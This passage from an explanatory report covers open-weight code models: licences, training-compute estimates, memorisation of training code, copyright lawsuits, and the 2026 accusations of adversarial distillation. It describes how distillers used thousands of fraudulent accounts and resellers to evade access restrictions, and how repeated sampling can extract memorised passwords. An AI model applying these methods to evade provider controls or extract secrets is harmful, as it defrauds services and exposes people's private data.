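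Apertus is released under Apache 2.0, which has no list of banned uses. The limits on use are in a separate policy that people must accept before downloading the weights. But Apache 2.0 also lets people redistribute the model, so someone who accepts the policy can post a copy elsewhere, and people who download that copy will not have agreed to the policy. The Apertus team makes no claim about whether these arrangements are legally sufficient.

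Access to Code Llama is also restricted. The European Open Source AI Index's *CodeLlama* (2026) records that people must request access and sign a consent form to get the Llama 2 weights on which the model is based. Such restrictions can't prevent leaks, as Meta had already found when the first Llama's weights leaked.

### Whether anyone can enforce a licence

A developer might not own any rights in its model's weights that it can license. Copyright protects works by human authors. Engineers choose the training data and the structure of the network, but an automatic process computes the weights, and nobody picks any of the 753 billion numbers in GLM-5.3. A court might decide that the engineers' choices make them authors, or that the weights are the output of a machine, with no human author. Copyright is more likely to protect the program that loads the weights, at least where people wrote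 it.

Whether copyright covers weights affects how a developer can enforce a licence, because copyright binds everyone, while a contract binds only those who agreed to it. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. The owner can then ask a court to stop them, even if the two have never dealt with each other. If copyright doesn't cover weights, the developer has to show that the user accepted a contract.

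An older American case, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), suggests what would happen then. ProCD sold a telephone directory on disc under a licence that banned commercial use, and Matthew Zeidenberg resold the listings online. The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but still ruled for ProCD, because Zeidenberg had accepted the licence shown on screen. The judges added that the licence would not bind someone who found a disc on the street. A person who clicks "agree" at the Apertus gate is in much the same position as Zeidenberg, while a person who downloads a reposted copy is more like the one who found the disc. Courts in other countries may rule differently.

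Even a clear licence can be interpreted in different ways. Brand and Lambert point out that the English text of the GLM-5.3 licence doesn't define "affiliates", while the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines.

A developer can enforce a licence only if it finds out about a breach. It can't see what happens on another company's own computers, and a fine-tuned model inside a product may be hard to recognise. A model's abilities can sometimes indicate which model it was built from. In 2024, the Chinese developers of a model called MiniCPM noticed that Llama 3-V, from a small team that included Stanford students, could read characters on ancient bamboo strips. The Chinese team had scanned and labelled those strips and had not published the data. The Llama 3-V team apologised and withdrew its model.

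Cursor's failure to mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 was a more ambiguous case. Kimi K2.5 had the same display rule as Kimi K2, and Cursor had announced in November 2025 that it was earning at a rate of over $1 billion a year, about four times the threshold. But Moonshot made no public complaint, and the commercial agreement that covered Cursor's use of the model through Fireworks may have replaced the ordinary terms. The K3 licence explicitly exempts customers of Moonshot's "certified inference partners" from the display rule. Criticism from other developers led Cursor to admit the omission without a lawsuit.

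Developers have had some success with takedown requests. After the Llama leak in 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that downloaded the leaked weights. GitHub removed the program, but the weights continued to circulate. A website may comply with a notice simply to avoid a dispute, and no court seems to have ruled on a breach of an open-weight model's licence.

### Why licences bind firms more than criminals

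Companies often obey licences that nobody has tested in court. A firm with customers and investors has money to lose, and a buyer's lawyers will probably ask what its product is built on. A company that hosts models is especially easy to check, because it has to advertise which ones it offers. The new Chinese licences are aimed at hosts and makers of well-known products, the businesses most likely to comply.

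The ban on malware in StarCoder's licence probably doesn't stop many attacks. Someone who writes ransomware already risks prison, and breaking the licence adds only the risk of a civil claim from a developer that doesn't know who they are. The ban may still be useful against a careless company, or give a website a reason to remove a model that someone has tuned for crime. MiniMax's ban on military use probably doesn't prevent much military use either, because an army is unlikely to tell MiniMax how it uses the model.

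Under Z.ai's clause, a host with more than $10 billion in revenue "must pass Z.AI's security review" before using GLM-5.3 commercially, and Z.ai decides the scope and method. The threshold is 500 times as high as Moonshot's, so the review applies only to very large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which already have large security teams. A small host that doesn't check its customers at all is exempt. If the aim were to stop criminals from renting the model, it would make more sense to review small hosts and exempt large ones. The clause may instead be meant to give Z.ai some bargaining power over the largest cloud companies.

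### The dispute over the name "open source"

Every custom licence in the first table restricts some uses, so none meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Some developers use the term anyway. Alibaba calls Qwen the world's most-downloaded open-source model family, according to eWeek, although it has put its largest Qwen model under a custom licence. Meta called Llama open source for years. When the Open Source Initiative published its definition in 2024, Meta argued that modern AI models are too complex for older ideas of open source.

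There are reasonable arguments for tolerating licences that fall outside the definition of open source. According to the Italian post on GLM-5.3, Z.ai's clause keeps the licence outside that definition but makes no difference to any European company of normal size. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) argues that even partly open models can cut costs and help firms outside the leading group learn the technology and perhaps compete. Supporters of responsible-use licences add that a developer should be able to object when someone uses its work to hurt people, and that a strict definition leaves no room for this.

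Critics call companies' loose use of the term "open source" by the name "open washing", because it makes them look more transparent and generous than they are. It also makes more work for programmers, who are used to installing open-source software without consulting a lawyer because they know roughly what the term allows. If the term also covers licences with revenue limits and banned uses, they have to read each licence. Some governments exempt open-source models from certain rules, which gives developers another reason to stretch the term.

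The critics are right that models with restrictive licences shouldn't be called "open source", though the restricted models are no less useful for it. "Open weight" is an accurate alternative, and Willison credits Moonshot with using it consistently in its own materials on K3. The term fits because anyone can download and run K3, and most people who do will never have to ask Moonshot for anything. One user in a Hugging Face discussion, *I was here!!! Bemol*, disagrees, calling K3 "not even open weights" because a host with more than $20 million in revenue has to ask permission.

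## Training an equivalent model from scratch

Someone who can't get a model's weights, or can't accept the licence, may train a new model instead. In 2022, Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University explained that API access to Codex was not enough for them because they could not fine-tune the model for other tasks, study its internals, shrink it to run more cheaply or attach new components. OpenAI had not disclosed the exact training data either.

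BigCode's members also wanted a say in the design. Li and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely get to influence a company's model, even if the company later publishes it in full. A business may want to stop depending on a supplier, which is presumably one reason Cursor is training its own model with SpaceX after building on Moonshot's.

They all need the same things:

- Data. Public repositories supply plenty of code, though much of it is duplicated or useless.
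- A recipe, meaning the structure of the network, the rules for cleaning the data and the training settings. Companies usually publish only parts of theirs.
- Compute, which means many GPUs working together for weeks or months.
- Staff who can keep the run going and notice when something is wrong with the data.

### PolyCoder, trained on one machine

Xu and colleagues wanted a public model trained only on code, in many programming languages. In October 2021 they copied popular GitHub repositories in 12 languages, 631 GB in all. They removed very long and very short files, then exact duplicates, which left 24 million files totaling about 250 GB.

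The group tried to follow OpenAI's description of how it trained Codex but found it ambiguous. For example, OpenAI had removed automatically generated files without making clear how it recognised them, so the group skipped that step. The group took the model's structure and most of the settings from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, because it could not afford to test alternatives.

The largest PolyCoder has 2.7 billion weights. Training it took about six weeks on a single machine with eight Nvidia RTX 8000 GPUs, or roughly 8,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for an hour). It processed 39 billion tokens in 150,000 steps. Models like this were usually trained for 320,000 steps, but its developers could not afford that many, and PolyCoder was still improving when they stopped.

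The results on HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 Python problems, were poor.

| Model | Weights | Python tokens in training | Solved with one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder | 2.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 5.6% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 4.3 billion | 6.4% |
| Codex, small version | 0.3 billion | 100 billion | 13.2% |
| Codex, largest version | 12 billion | 100 billion | 28.8% |

Size can't be the main reason PolyCoder did worse than Codex, because the small Codex model had a ninth of PolyCoder's weights and solved more than twice as many problems. Codex was trained on forty times as much Python. OpenAI also started from GPT-3, which had already been trained on English text, and HumanEval's problems are described in English. The only English in PolyCoder's training data was in the code comments.

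### What the result in C means

PolyCoder did beat Codex on one measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that people have already written. If a file has N tokens and the model gives the i-th token a probability pᵢ after reading the ones before it, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perfect predictor would score 1. A score of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

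On 100 files written in C, PolyCoder had a perplexity of 2.33 and Codex 2.55, where lower is better. This means PolyCoder typically gave the correct next token a probability of 43%, and Codex 39%. Codex did better in the other eleven languages, often by a lot. In Python, its perplexity was 1.47 and PolyCoder's was 3.18, which correspond to probabilities of 68% and 31%.

A university group with one machine could match a commercial model at predicting C. Xu and colleagues think PolyCoder did well in C because C was the largest part of its training data. They also warn that Codex may have been trained on some of the test files. That would have improved Codex's scores, so it can't explain why PolyCoder beat Codex in C, but it may exaggerate Codex's lead in other languages.

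The result does not show that PolyCoder writes better C programs. A model can have a low perplexity because it predicts brackets, variable names and routine lines well, yet still make a mistake in one line that causes the program to fail. The researchers never ran any C that PolyCoder wrote, because HumanEval covers only Python. They found that models with a lower perplexity in Python tended to solve more HumanEval problems, which is some reason to expect decent C from PolyCoder. But its lead over GPT-NeoX, a general model from the non-profit EleutherAI that scored 2.37 in C, is too small to mean much in a test of 100 files.

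PolyCoder gave researchers a model whose internals they could examine, which was much of what they had wanted, but it was not nearly good enough to replace Codex.

### StarCoder

BigCode had far more help, with eighteen volunteers looking through samples of files with 300 different extensions to check that they contained ordinary code written by people. They found that more than half of the files with one extension were really XML, a format for storing data. The project then excluded 36 of the extensions. Filters cut the HTML from 147 GB to 29 GB and removed about 98% of the JSON, another data format. BigCode still left out Swift, Apple's programming language, by mistake.

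BigCode trained the base model on one trillion tokens, using 512 Nvidia A100 GPUs for 24 days. It then trained the model on another 35 billion tokens of Python to produce StarCoder.

Li and colleagues report that StarCoder matched or beat code-cushman-001, a version of Codex that OpenAI had offered through its API. StarCoder solved about 34% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt. Outsiders had therefore built an equivalent, but it had taken them almost two years. Two months before StarCoder came out, OpenAI had released GPT-4, which solved 67%.

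### The arithmetic of a training run

A simple rule gives the approximate compute for a run like StarCoder's. When the model predicts a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many, another four. The total is therefore 6 × weights × tokens:

6 × 15.5 billion × 1 trillion = 9.3 × 10²² operations

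Running 512 chips for 24 days takes about 295,000 chip-hours. The *StarCoder* paper reports 320,256, which is 9% more, or about 26 days. Rounding or interruptions could account for the difference. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used for training, so 320,256 chip-hours at full speed would be 3.6 × 10²³ operations. StarCoder's run achieved about a quarter of that, which is plausible because chips in a large cluster spend a lot of time waiting for each other.

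At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $640,000, excluding wages, storage and any failed attempts. The chips drew an average of 280 watts each and used 90 megawatt-hours in total. Adding 20% for cooling and other overheads brings this to 108 megawatt-hours, about what ten American homes use in a year.

By the same rule, PolyCoder took 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/150 of StarCoder's total.

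### How far this is from the frontier

Developers of closed models rarely say how much compute they use, but Anthropic recently did. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says this includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A commenter there adds that the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, could have used more without contradicting the statement.

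The limit of 10²⁶ operations is about 1,100 times StarCoder's compute and 160,000 times PolyCoder's. BigCode's 512 chips would have needed about 70 years to reach it. Newer H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would need about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Many large companies and most governments could afford that, if they could get the chips.

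An outsider would probably have to spend far more than the cost of the final training run, because many experiments come before it. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that presumably went on serving customers, but even a tenth of it would pay for seven $140 million runs in three months.

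IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that much of the recent improvement in models came from better algorithms. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If so, a competitor with the same chips but less efficient training methods would produce a worse model.

The 6 × weights × tokens rule also works less well for recent models than for StarCoder. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that learning to predict text used to account for 90–99% of training compute. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and for generating artificial training data, which simple counts often miss.

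### Models with published data

Several groups have continued to publish everything needed to repeat their training. OpenCoder, from November 2024, is a code model with 8 billion weights. Its makers trained it on 2.5 trillion tokens in 96,000 H100 hours, which would cost about $190,000 at $2 an hour. The version tuned to follow instructions solved over 80% of HumanEval problems, well above GPT-4's original score.

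A year later, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released Olmo 3, a family of general models that also write code. The largest has 32 billion weights. Ai2 put the cost at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100s. The version that reasons before answering performed almost as well as Qwen3 32B, an Alibaba model of the same size, though it did somewhat worse on programming-contest problems. Alibaba used about six times as much training data.

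The table applies the rule to all of these models and to DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model when it came out in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, so only those 37 billion count under the rule.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder (2022) | 2.7 billion | 39 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.0006% |
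| StarCoder (2023) | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 9.3 × 10²² | 0.09% |
| OpenCoder (2024) | 8 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1% |

Fully documented models can thus get close to good open-weight models of their own size, but the best open-weight models are much larger. GLM-5.3 is 23 times the size of Olmo 3, and both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are probably well ahead of any model whose training data is entirely public.

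OpenCoder used only about 30% more compute than StarCoder and got far better results, so matching older models is becoming much cheaper. In an older forecast, the think tank CNAS estimated that the cost would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $140 million to train today would cost about $35 million in a year and $9 million in two. A closed developer therefore has to keep improving its models to stay ahead, because outsiders can eventually afford to repeat its earlier work.

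### Building on published weights

Most people who want a good code model don't start from nothing. They take published weights and train them further on code.

Starting from an existing model can save most of the compute. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2, which had already seen 2 trillion tokens, on another 500 billion, mostly code. For most sizes, this further training took only about a fifth of the total compute. Cursor saved a much smaller share with Composer 2.5, because most of the compute went into Cursor's own further training. As developers put more compute into later training, starting from an existing model saves a smaller share of the total.

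Building on an existing model such as Kimi K2.5 doesn't suit people who retrain because they need to know the training data. They can document every file they add and still not know what data Moonshot used.

### Learning from another model's answers

The other shortcut, distillation, doesn't require access to a stronger model's weights. A developer writes many programming tasks, sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers. The developer can run the code, discard whatever fails and fine-tune its own model on the rest. It can also ask the stronger model to invent tasks for reinforcement learning, or to grade attempts by the developer's model.

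Distillation is normal practice. Companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Ai2 used answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models in the later training of Olmo 3. The dispute is about distilling a closed model against its owner's terms, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls "adversarial distillation".

Distillation can be cheap. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, that is about 32 billion tokens, which would cost about $480,000 at $15 per million. But that is only about 0.2% of the amount of text used to train DeepSeek-V3. Distillation therefore can't replace the first stage of training, and a company needs a good base model before it can gain much by training on another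 model's answers. Distillation can replace some of the worked examples and feedback used in later stages, which the company would otherwise have to pay experts or run its own experiments to produce.

### The accusations of 2026

The main accusations came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government. The table draws on Anthropic's announcement and on these sources:

- The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), for OpenAI's memo to American lawmakers in February.
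- Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, for the accusation in June.
- NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from three American security agencies.
- Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, for OpenAI's accusation in September.

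| Date | Accuser | Accused | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Staff disguised their access to OpenAI's models |
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges, on coding and the use of tools |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million, on coding, tools and data analysis |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000, on reasoning and grading |
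| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28 million responses |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | The same four, StepFun and Z.ai | Billions of tokens from several American models |
| 30 September | OpenAI | People working for Moonshot | Part of a campaign to extract hidden reasoning |

Anthropic gave the most detail. It says the three companies named in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts because it does not sell access to Claude in China. They got many of these through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might not look odd for a busy programmer. Anthropic says the pattern became clear only when it saw hundreds of accounts sending variations of the same prompt.

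Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, shared payment methods and information attached to the requests. Some of this information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This evidence is fairly specific, but readers can't inspect the underlying records and have to rely on Anthropic's description of them.

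OpenAI gave less support for its September accusation. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by 28 July the number of users had grown to 15,000. It said people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it was not sure that all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and told him it was withholding further details for security reasons.

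### The replies

The companies have said little about the details. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not responded either when Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

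China's commerce ministry replied to the American agencies on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to hold back Chinese companies. The ministry is right that distillation is widely used, and Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself, but this does not rebut the charge that companies used fake accounts to break the terms of service.

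In July, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that independent researchers saw no evidence for this, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

### How much the copying helped

The American agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They also call DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. The figure is reasonable for the final training run, but it certainly understates the cost of developing V3, since DeepSeek itself said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

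The advisory's dates weaken its case against DeepSeek. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of these came out after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until that September. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 later in 2025, so the agencies may have meant the updates, but DeepSeek cannot have used those eight models to make the original R1.

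A similar problem arises with Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released K3 in July, so any data taken could have affected only the last part of K3's training. The extraction that OpenAI reported peaked after Moonshot had announced K3.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that Anthropic's figures do not measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the two. None of the accused companies has any reason to publish such a test.

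ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a rough comparison. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. This suggests people in the industry think distillation saves a useful amount of time. It also shows that a Chinese company can develop models without it.

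Most likely, distillation shortened the later stages of training for several Chinese models, perhaps by months, but the companies still did most of the work themselves.

### What withholding the weights still achieves

Anyone who can ask a hosted model for code can use the answers to train another model, so keeping the weights private does not keep all of the first model's abilities private. The developer can slow this down by closing accounts and hiding its model's reasoning, but can't prevent it while still selling the answers.

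Withholding a model's weights works much better against criminal gangs than against large companies or governments. A gang is very unlikely to train a model with 10²⁵ operations, and distillation won't help it much without a strong base model and staff who know how to train it. A large company or government can train such a model or distill one. Withholding weights therefore mainly delays access, and criminals gain it once one of those companies publishes a model of its own.

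Safeguards may also limit what a rival can copy, since a rival can't train on answers the model refuses to give. Fable passes many high-risk security requests to a weaker model, so someone distilling it would get plenty of good code but few complete exploits. Kimi K3's results are weak evidence of this limit. K3 was much further behind the American models at building exploits than its general reputation for coding would suggest, but Moonshot may simply have trained it less on security. A developer can also add the missing skill through practice, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

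Vetted access makes copying harder still, because a rival has few accounts to hide among and the developer has checked all of them.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for limiting China's access to advanced chips, because collecting answers on this scale and training on them both take a lot of compute. The argument has some merit, but Anthropic competes with the companies that such limits would hold back.

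The American agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make those answers less useful for training. This would be risky for a code model. Distillers hide among ordinary customers, so a host would sometimes suspect the wrong account, and a programmer might then unknowingly put slightly worse code into a real product.

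## Copyright and personal data in the training code

Training a code model from scratch requires files that other people wrote. The model mostly learns general patterns from them, such as how a loop works or which functions usually go together. It also memorises some passages, meaning that it can repeat them exactly. Many of those passages come with licence terms, and a few contain passwords.

### How a model comes to repeat a file

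A passage that appears once in the training data usually has little effect on the weights. If it appears thousands of times, as the text of the MIT licence does, each repetition adjusts the weights in a similar direction, until the model can continue the passage from its opening words. No one chooses which passages the model memorises, and reading the weights does not reveal them.

The usual test is to give the model the first part of a file from its training data and check whether it produces the next part exactly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats a success as evidence that the passage is in the weights. A failure is weaker evidence, because another prompt might have worked. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes two other approaches. Some researchers let a model write from an empty prompt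 and search its training data for matches, while others look for secrets such as passwords and API keys.

A short exact match is weak evidence that a model memorized its training code, because any competent model can guess a closing bracket. The chance that a model writes a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct token in turn. PolyCoder typically gave the next token in a C file a probability of 43%. At that rate, it would write 50 correct tokens in a row less than once in a billion billion attempts. At 99% per token, the chance would be 61%. So luck is not a plausible explanation when a model reproduces 50 distinctive tokens.

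A single attempt can miss a memorised passage. If a model has a 90% chance of writing each token correctly, it reproduces a 50-token passage in full only 0.5% of the time, but someone who tries 200 times has about a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. A host might notice 200 identical requests. Someone who has downloaded the weights can make as many attempts as they like, or calculate the passage's probability directly.

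### Rates for code models

*How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) tested whether StarCoder2, the successor to StarCoder, would reproduce samples of its training data when given 100 tokens from each. The version with 15 billion weights reproduced 45.5% of the samples, and the version with 3 billion reproduced 38.9%. Longer prompts extracted more.

The researchers extracted up to 80% of the samples that mainly held data and 75% of the licences, but only 30% of the code and documentation. Copyright holders therefore often have the least reason to sue over the material that is easiest to extract, although data files can also contain personal details.

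The researchers got these figures by trying to extract training data, giving StarCoder2 exact openings to work from, so the figures do not mean that the model copies nearly half of what it writes. In 2021, OpenAI found that fewer than 0.1% of Codex's outputs appeared to match its training data. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a service that makes ten million suggestions a day would produce about 10,000 copied passages daily.

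### Why this affects the choice of release

A passage copied from the training code can create legal problems for whoever uses it. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to offer its source code on the same terms. If a code model inserts a long copyleft function into a company's closed-source product, the function's author may be able to demand that the company follow the licence or stop distributing the code. Even the permissive MIT licence requires copies to include a copyright notice, which a model usually leaves out when it reproduces the code. The programmer who accepts the suggestion may not know that a licence applies.

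Training code also contains personal data. Programmers put their names and email addresses in files deliberately, and sometimes publish passwords by accident. They can delete the file and change the password, but a model trained on the old version keeps whatever it memorised. Li and colleagues point out that European privacy law lets people have their data corrected or deleted, which is very hard to do in a model's weights.

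A host can at least filter a model's output before it reaches the user. Copilot has an optional filter that compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with public code on GitHub. Customers can hide the matches or see links to the original repositories and their licences. If an author complains that their code is getting through, GitHub can adjust the filter for everyone at once.

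The filter can't detect code that exists only on other sites, and it may miss a passage if the variable names have changed. It also doesn't change the weights, so it wouldn't help if a court decided that the weights contain a copy.

A developer that publishes the weights can't make anyone use such a filter, so it has to do nearly all the work before release.

### What BigCode did before publishing StarCoder

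BigCode tried to deal with these problems mainly through The Stack, the collection of source code behind StarCoder. The work had five parts.

The version of The Stack that BigCode used contains only repositories with permissive licences, which let people reuse code with few conditions. This removes most of the copyleft problem, but permissive licences still usually require attribution. Licence labels can also be wrong. If someone copies a file from a copyleft project into a repository marked MIT, a filter that checks only the label will accept it.

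**Removing near-duplicates.** Programmers copy each other's files constantly, and repetition encourages memorisation. BigCode treated each file as a set of short sequences of five tokens and measured how much two sets, A and B, overlapped:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two files, J, is the number of sequences found in both divided by the number found in at least one of them. BigCode looked for pairs with a J of at least 0.7. Comparing every pair among millions of files would take far too long, so it used MinHash to estimate J. A formula turns each sequence into a random-looking number, and the computer keeps only the smallest number for each file. The chance that two files have the same smallest number equals J, so repeating this with many formulas gives a good estimate from a short list of numbers for each file.

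The method can miss files that are mostly the same. If two files have 100 sequences each and share 80 of them, J is 80/120, or 0.67, which is below the threshold, so both stay in the data. The method also compares whole files, so a licence notice at the top of thousands of otherwise different programs stays in the data thousands of times. This may partly explain why StarCoder2, which BigCode trained after similar cleaning, could still reproduce so many licences.

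Programmers could use a tool called "Am I in The Stack" to look up their code and ask BigCode to remove it. Only 44 people had opted out when BigCode processed the data for StarCoder, which included more than 20 million Java files alone. Most programmers had probably never heard of The Stack, though it may be that most didn't mind. An opt-out can also miss copies in other people's repositories, and it can't change a model that BigCode has already trained.

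**Redacting personal data.** Annotators marked 22,950 pieces of personal or secret information in 12,000 files. BigCode used these examples to train a small model to find names, email addresses, passwords and similar details, so that it could replace them before training StarCoder. Email addresses are fairly easy to find because they have a recognisable form. Passwords and keys are harder to find, because a password can look like any other string of characters, and they can also do the most damage if the detector misses them.

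**Helping users trace copied code.** BigCode's demonstration of StarCoder included a tool that first checks quickly whether output seems to come from the training data. If it does, the tool searches an index for the most similar files, giving more weight to rare words. The user can then look up the author and licence. Someone running StarCoder on their own computer can easily leave the tool out. The first check may also miss copied code that has been changed enough.

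BigCode's approach probably prevented a good deal of copying, and the tracing tool lets careful users follow the licences. But a password that the redaction missed is now in every copy of the weights.

### Doe v. GitHub

The best-known lawsuit about code models began in 2022, when anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex. They alleged that the tools sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without its accompanying names and licence terms. They relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that forbids removing copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work.

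The trial judge dismissed that claim, and the programmers appealed. On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). It accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of harm and could bring the case. But it held that Copilot does not "remove or alter" information from an existing copy, because it writes a new work that never had the information.

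In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomes the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case. Mullin argues that the programmers were trying to use a narrow rule to create broad new liability.

The ruling helps anyone who offers or publishes a code model in the western United States, but it leaves a lot undecided. The programmers also argued that the companies broke the law at the input stage, but they raised this too late for the court to consider it, so someone else could still try the argument. Two claims for breach of contract remain. The remaining complaint doesn't include a claim for ordinary copyright infringement, which doesn't depend on whether anyone removed a name.

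### Training and fair use in the United States

American law allows some copying without permission under a rule called fair use. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, most of them about training. In 2025, judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* held that training language models on copyrighted works was fair use, though in *Kadrey* the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that the model would harm the market for their books.

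The result was different in a case against Ross, a start-up that trained a legal research tool on summaries owned by Thomson Reuters. The trial court rejected Ross's fair use defence, mainly because Ross was building a competing product. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the ruling on 29 September. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court made clear this was not a generative AI case.

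Many open-source programmers may struggle to prove market harm because they give their code away. A company that sells a programming library has a better argument if a model can write a substitute for it.

### Whether the weights contain copies

These American cases leave open whether a memorised work counts in law as present in the weights. If it does, everyone who copies the weights also copies the work, so the question matters much more to someone who publishes weights than to a host. Two European courts gave what look like opposite answers in November 2025.

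In Munich, the plaintiff was GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and composers. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine songs, using prompts as simple as a request by title. ChatGPT supplied recognisable versions without searching the web. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of the lyrics, even though nobody could identify a separate record of any song. German law lets developers copy works for text and data mining, but the court held that this covers preparing the training data, not memorising the works. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs.

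OpenAI has appealed, and German scholars disagree about the ruling. Förster (2026) quotes one who finds it essentially convincing and another who objects that the numbers in a model do not represent any particular work.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into Britain. The judge found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are only the product of patterns learned in training (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

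According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the question was new and could affect AI models and other software generally. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

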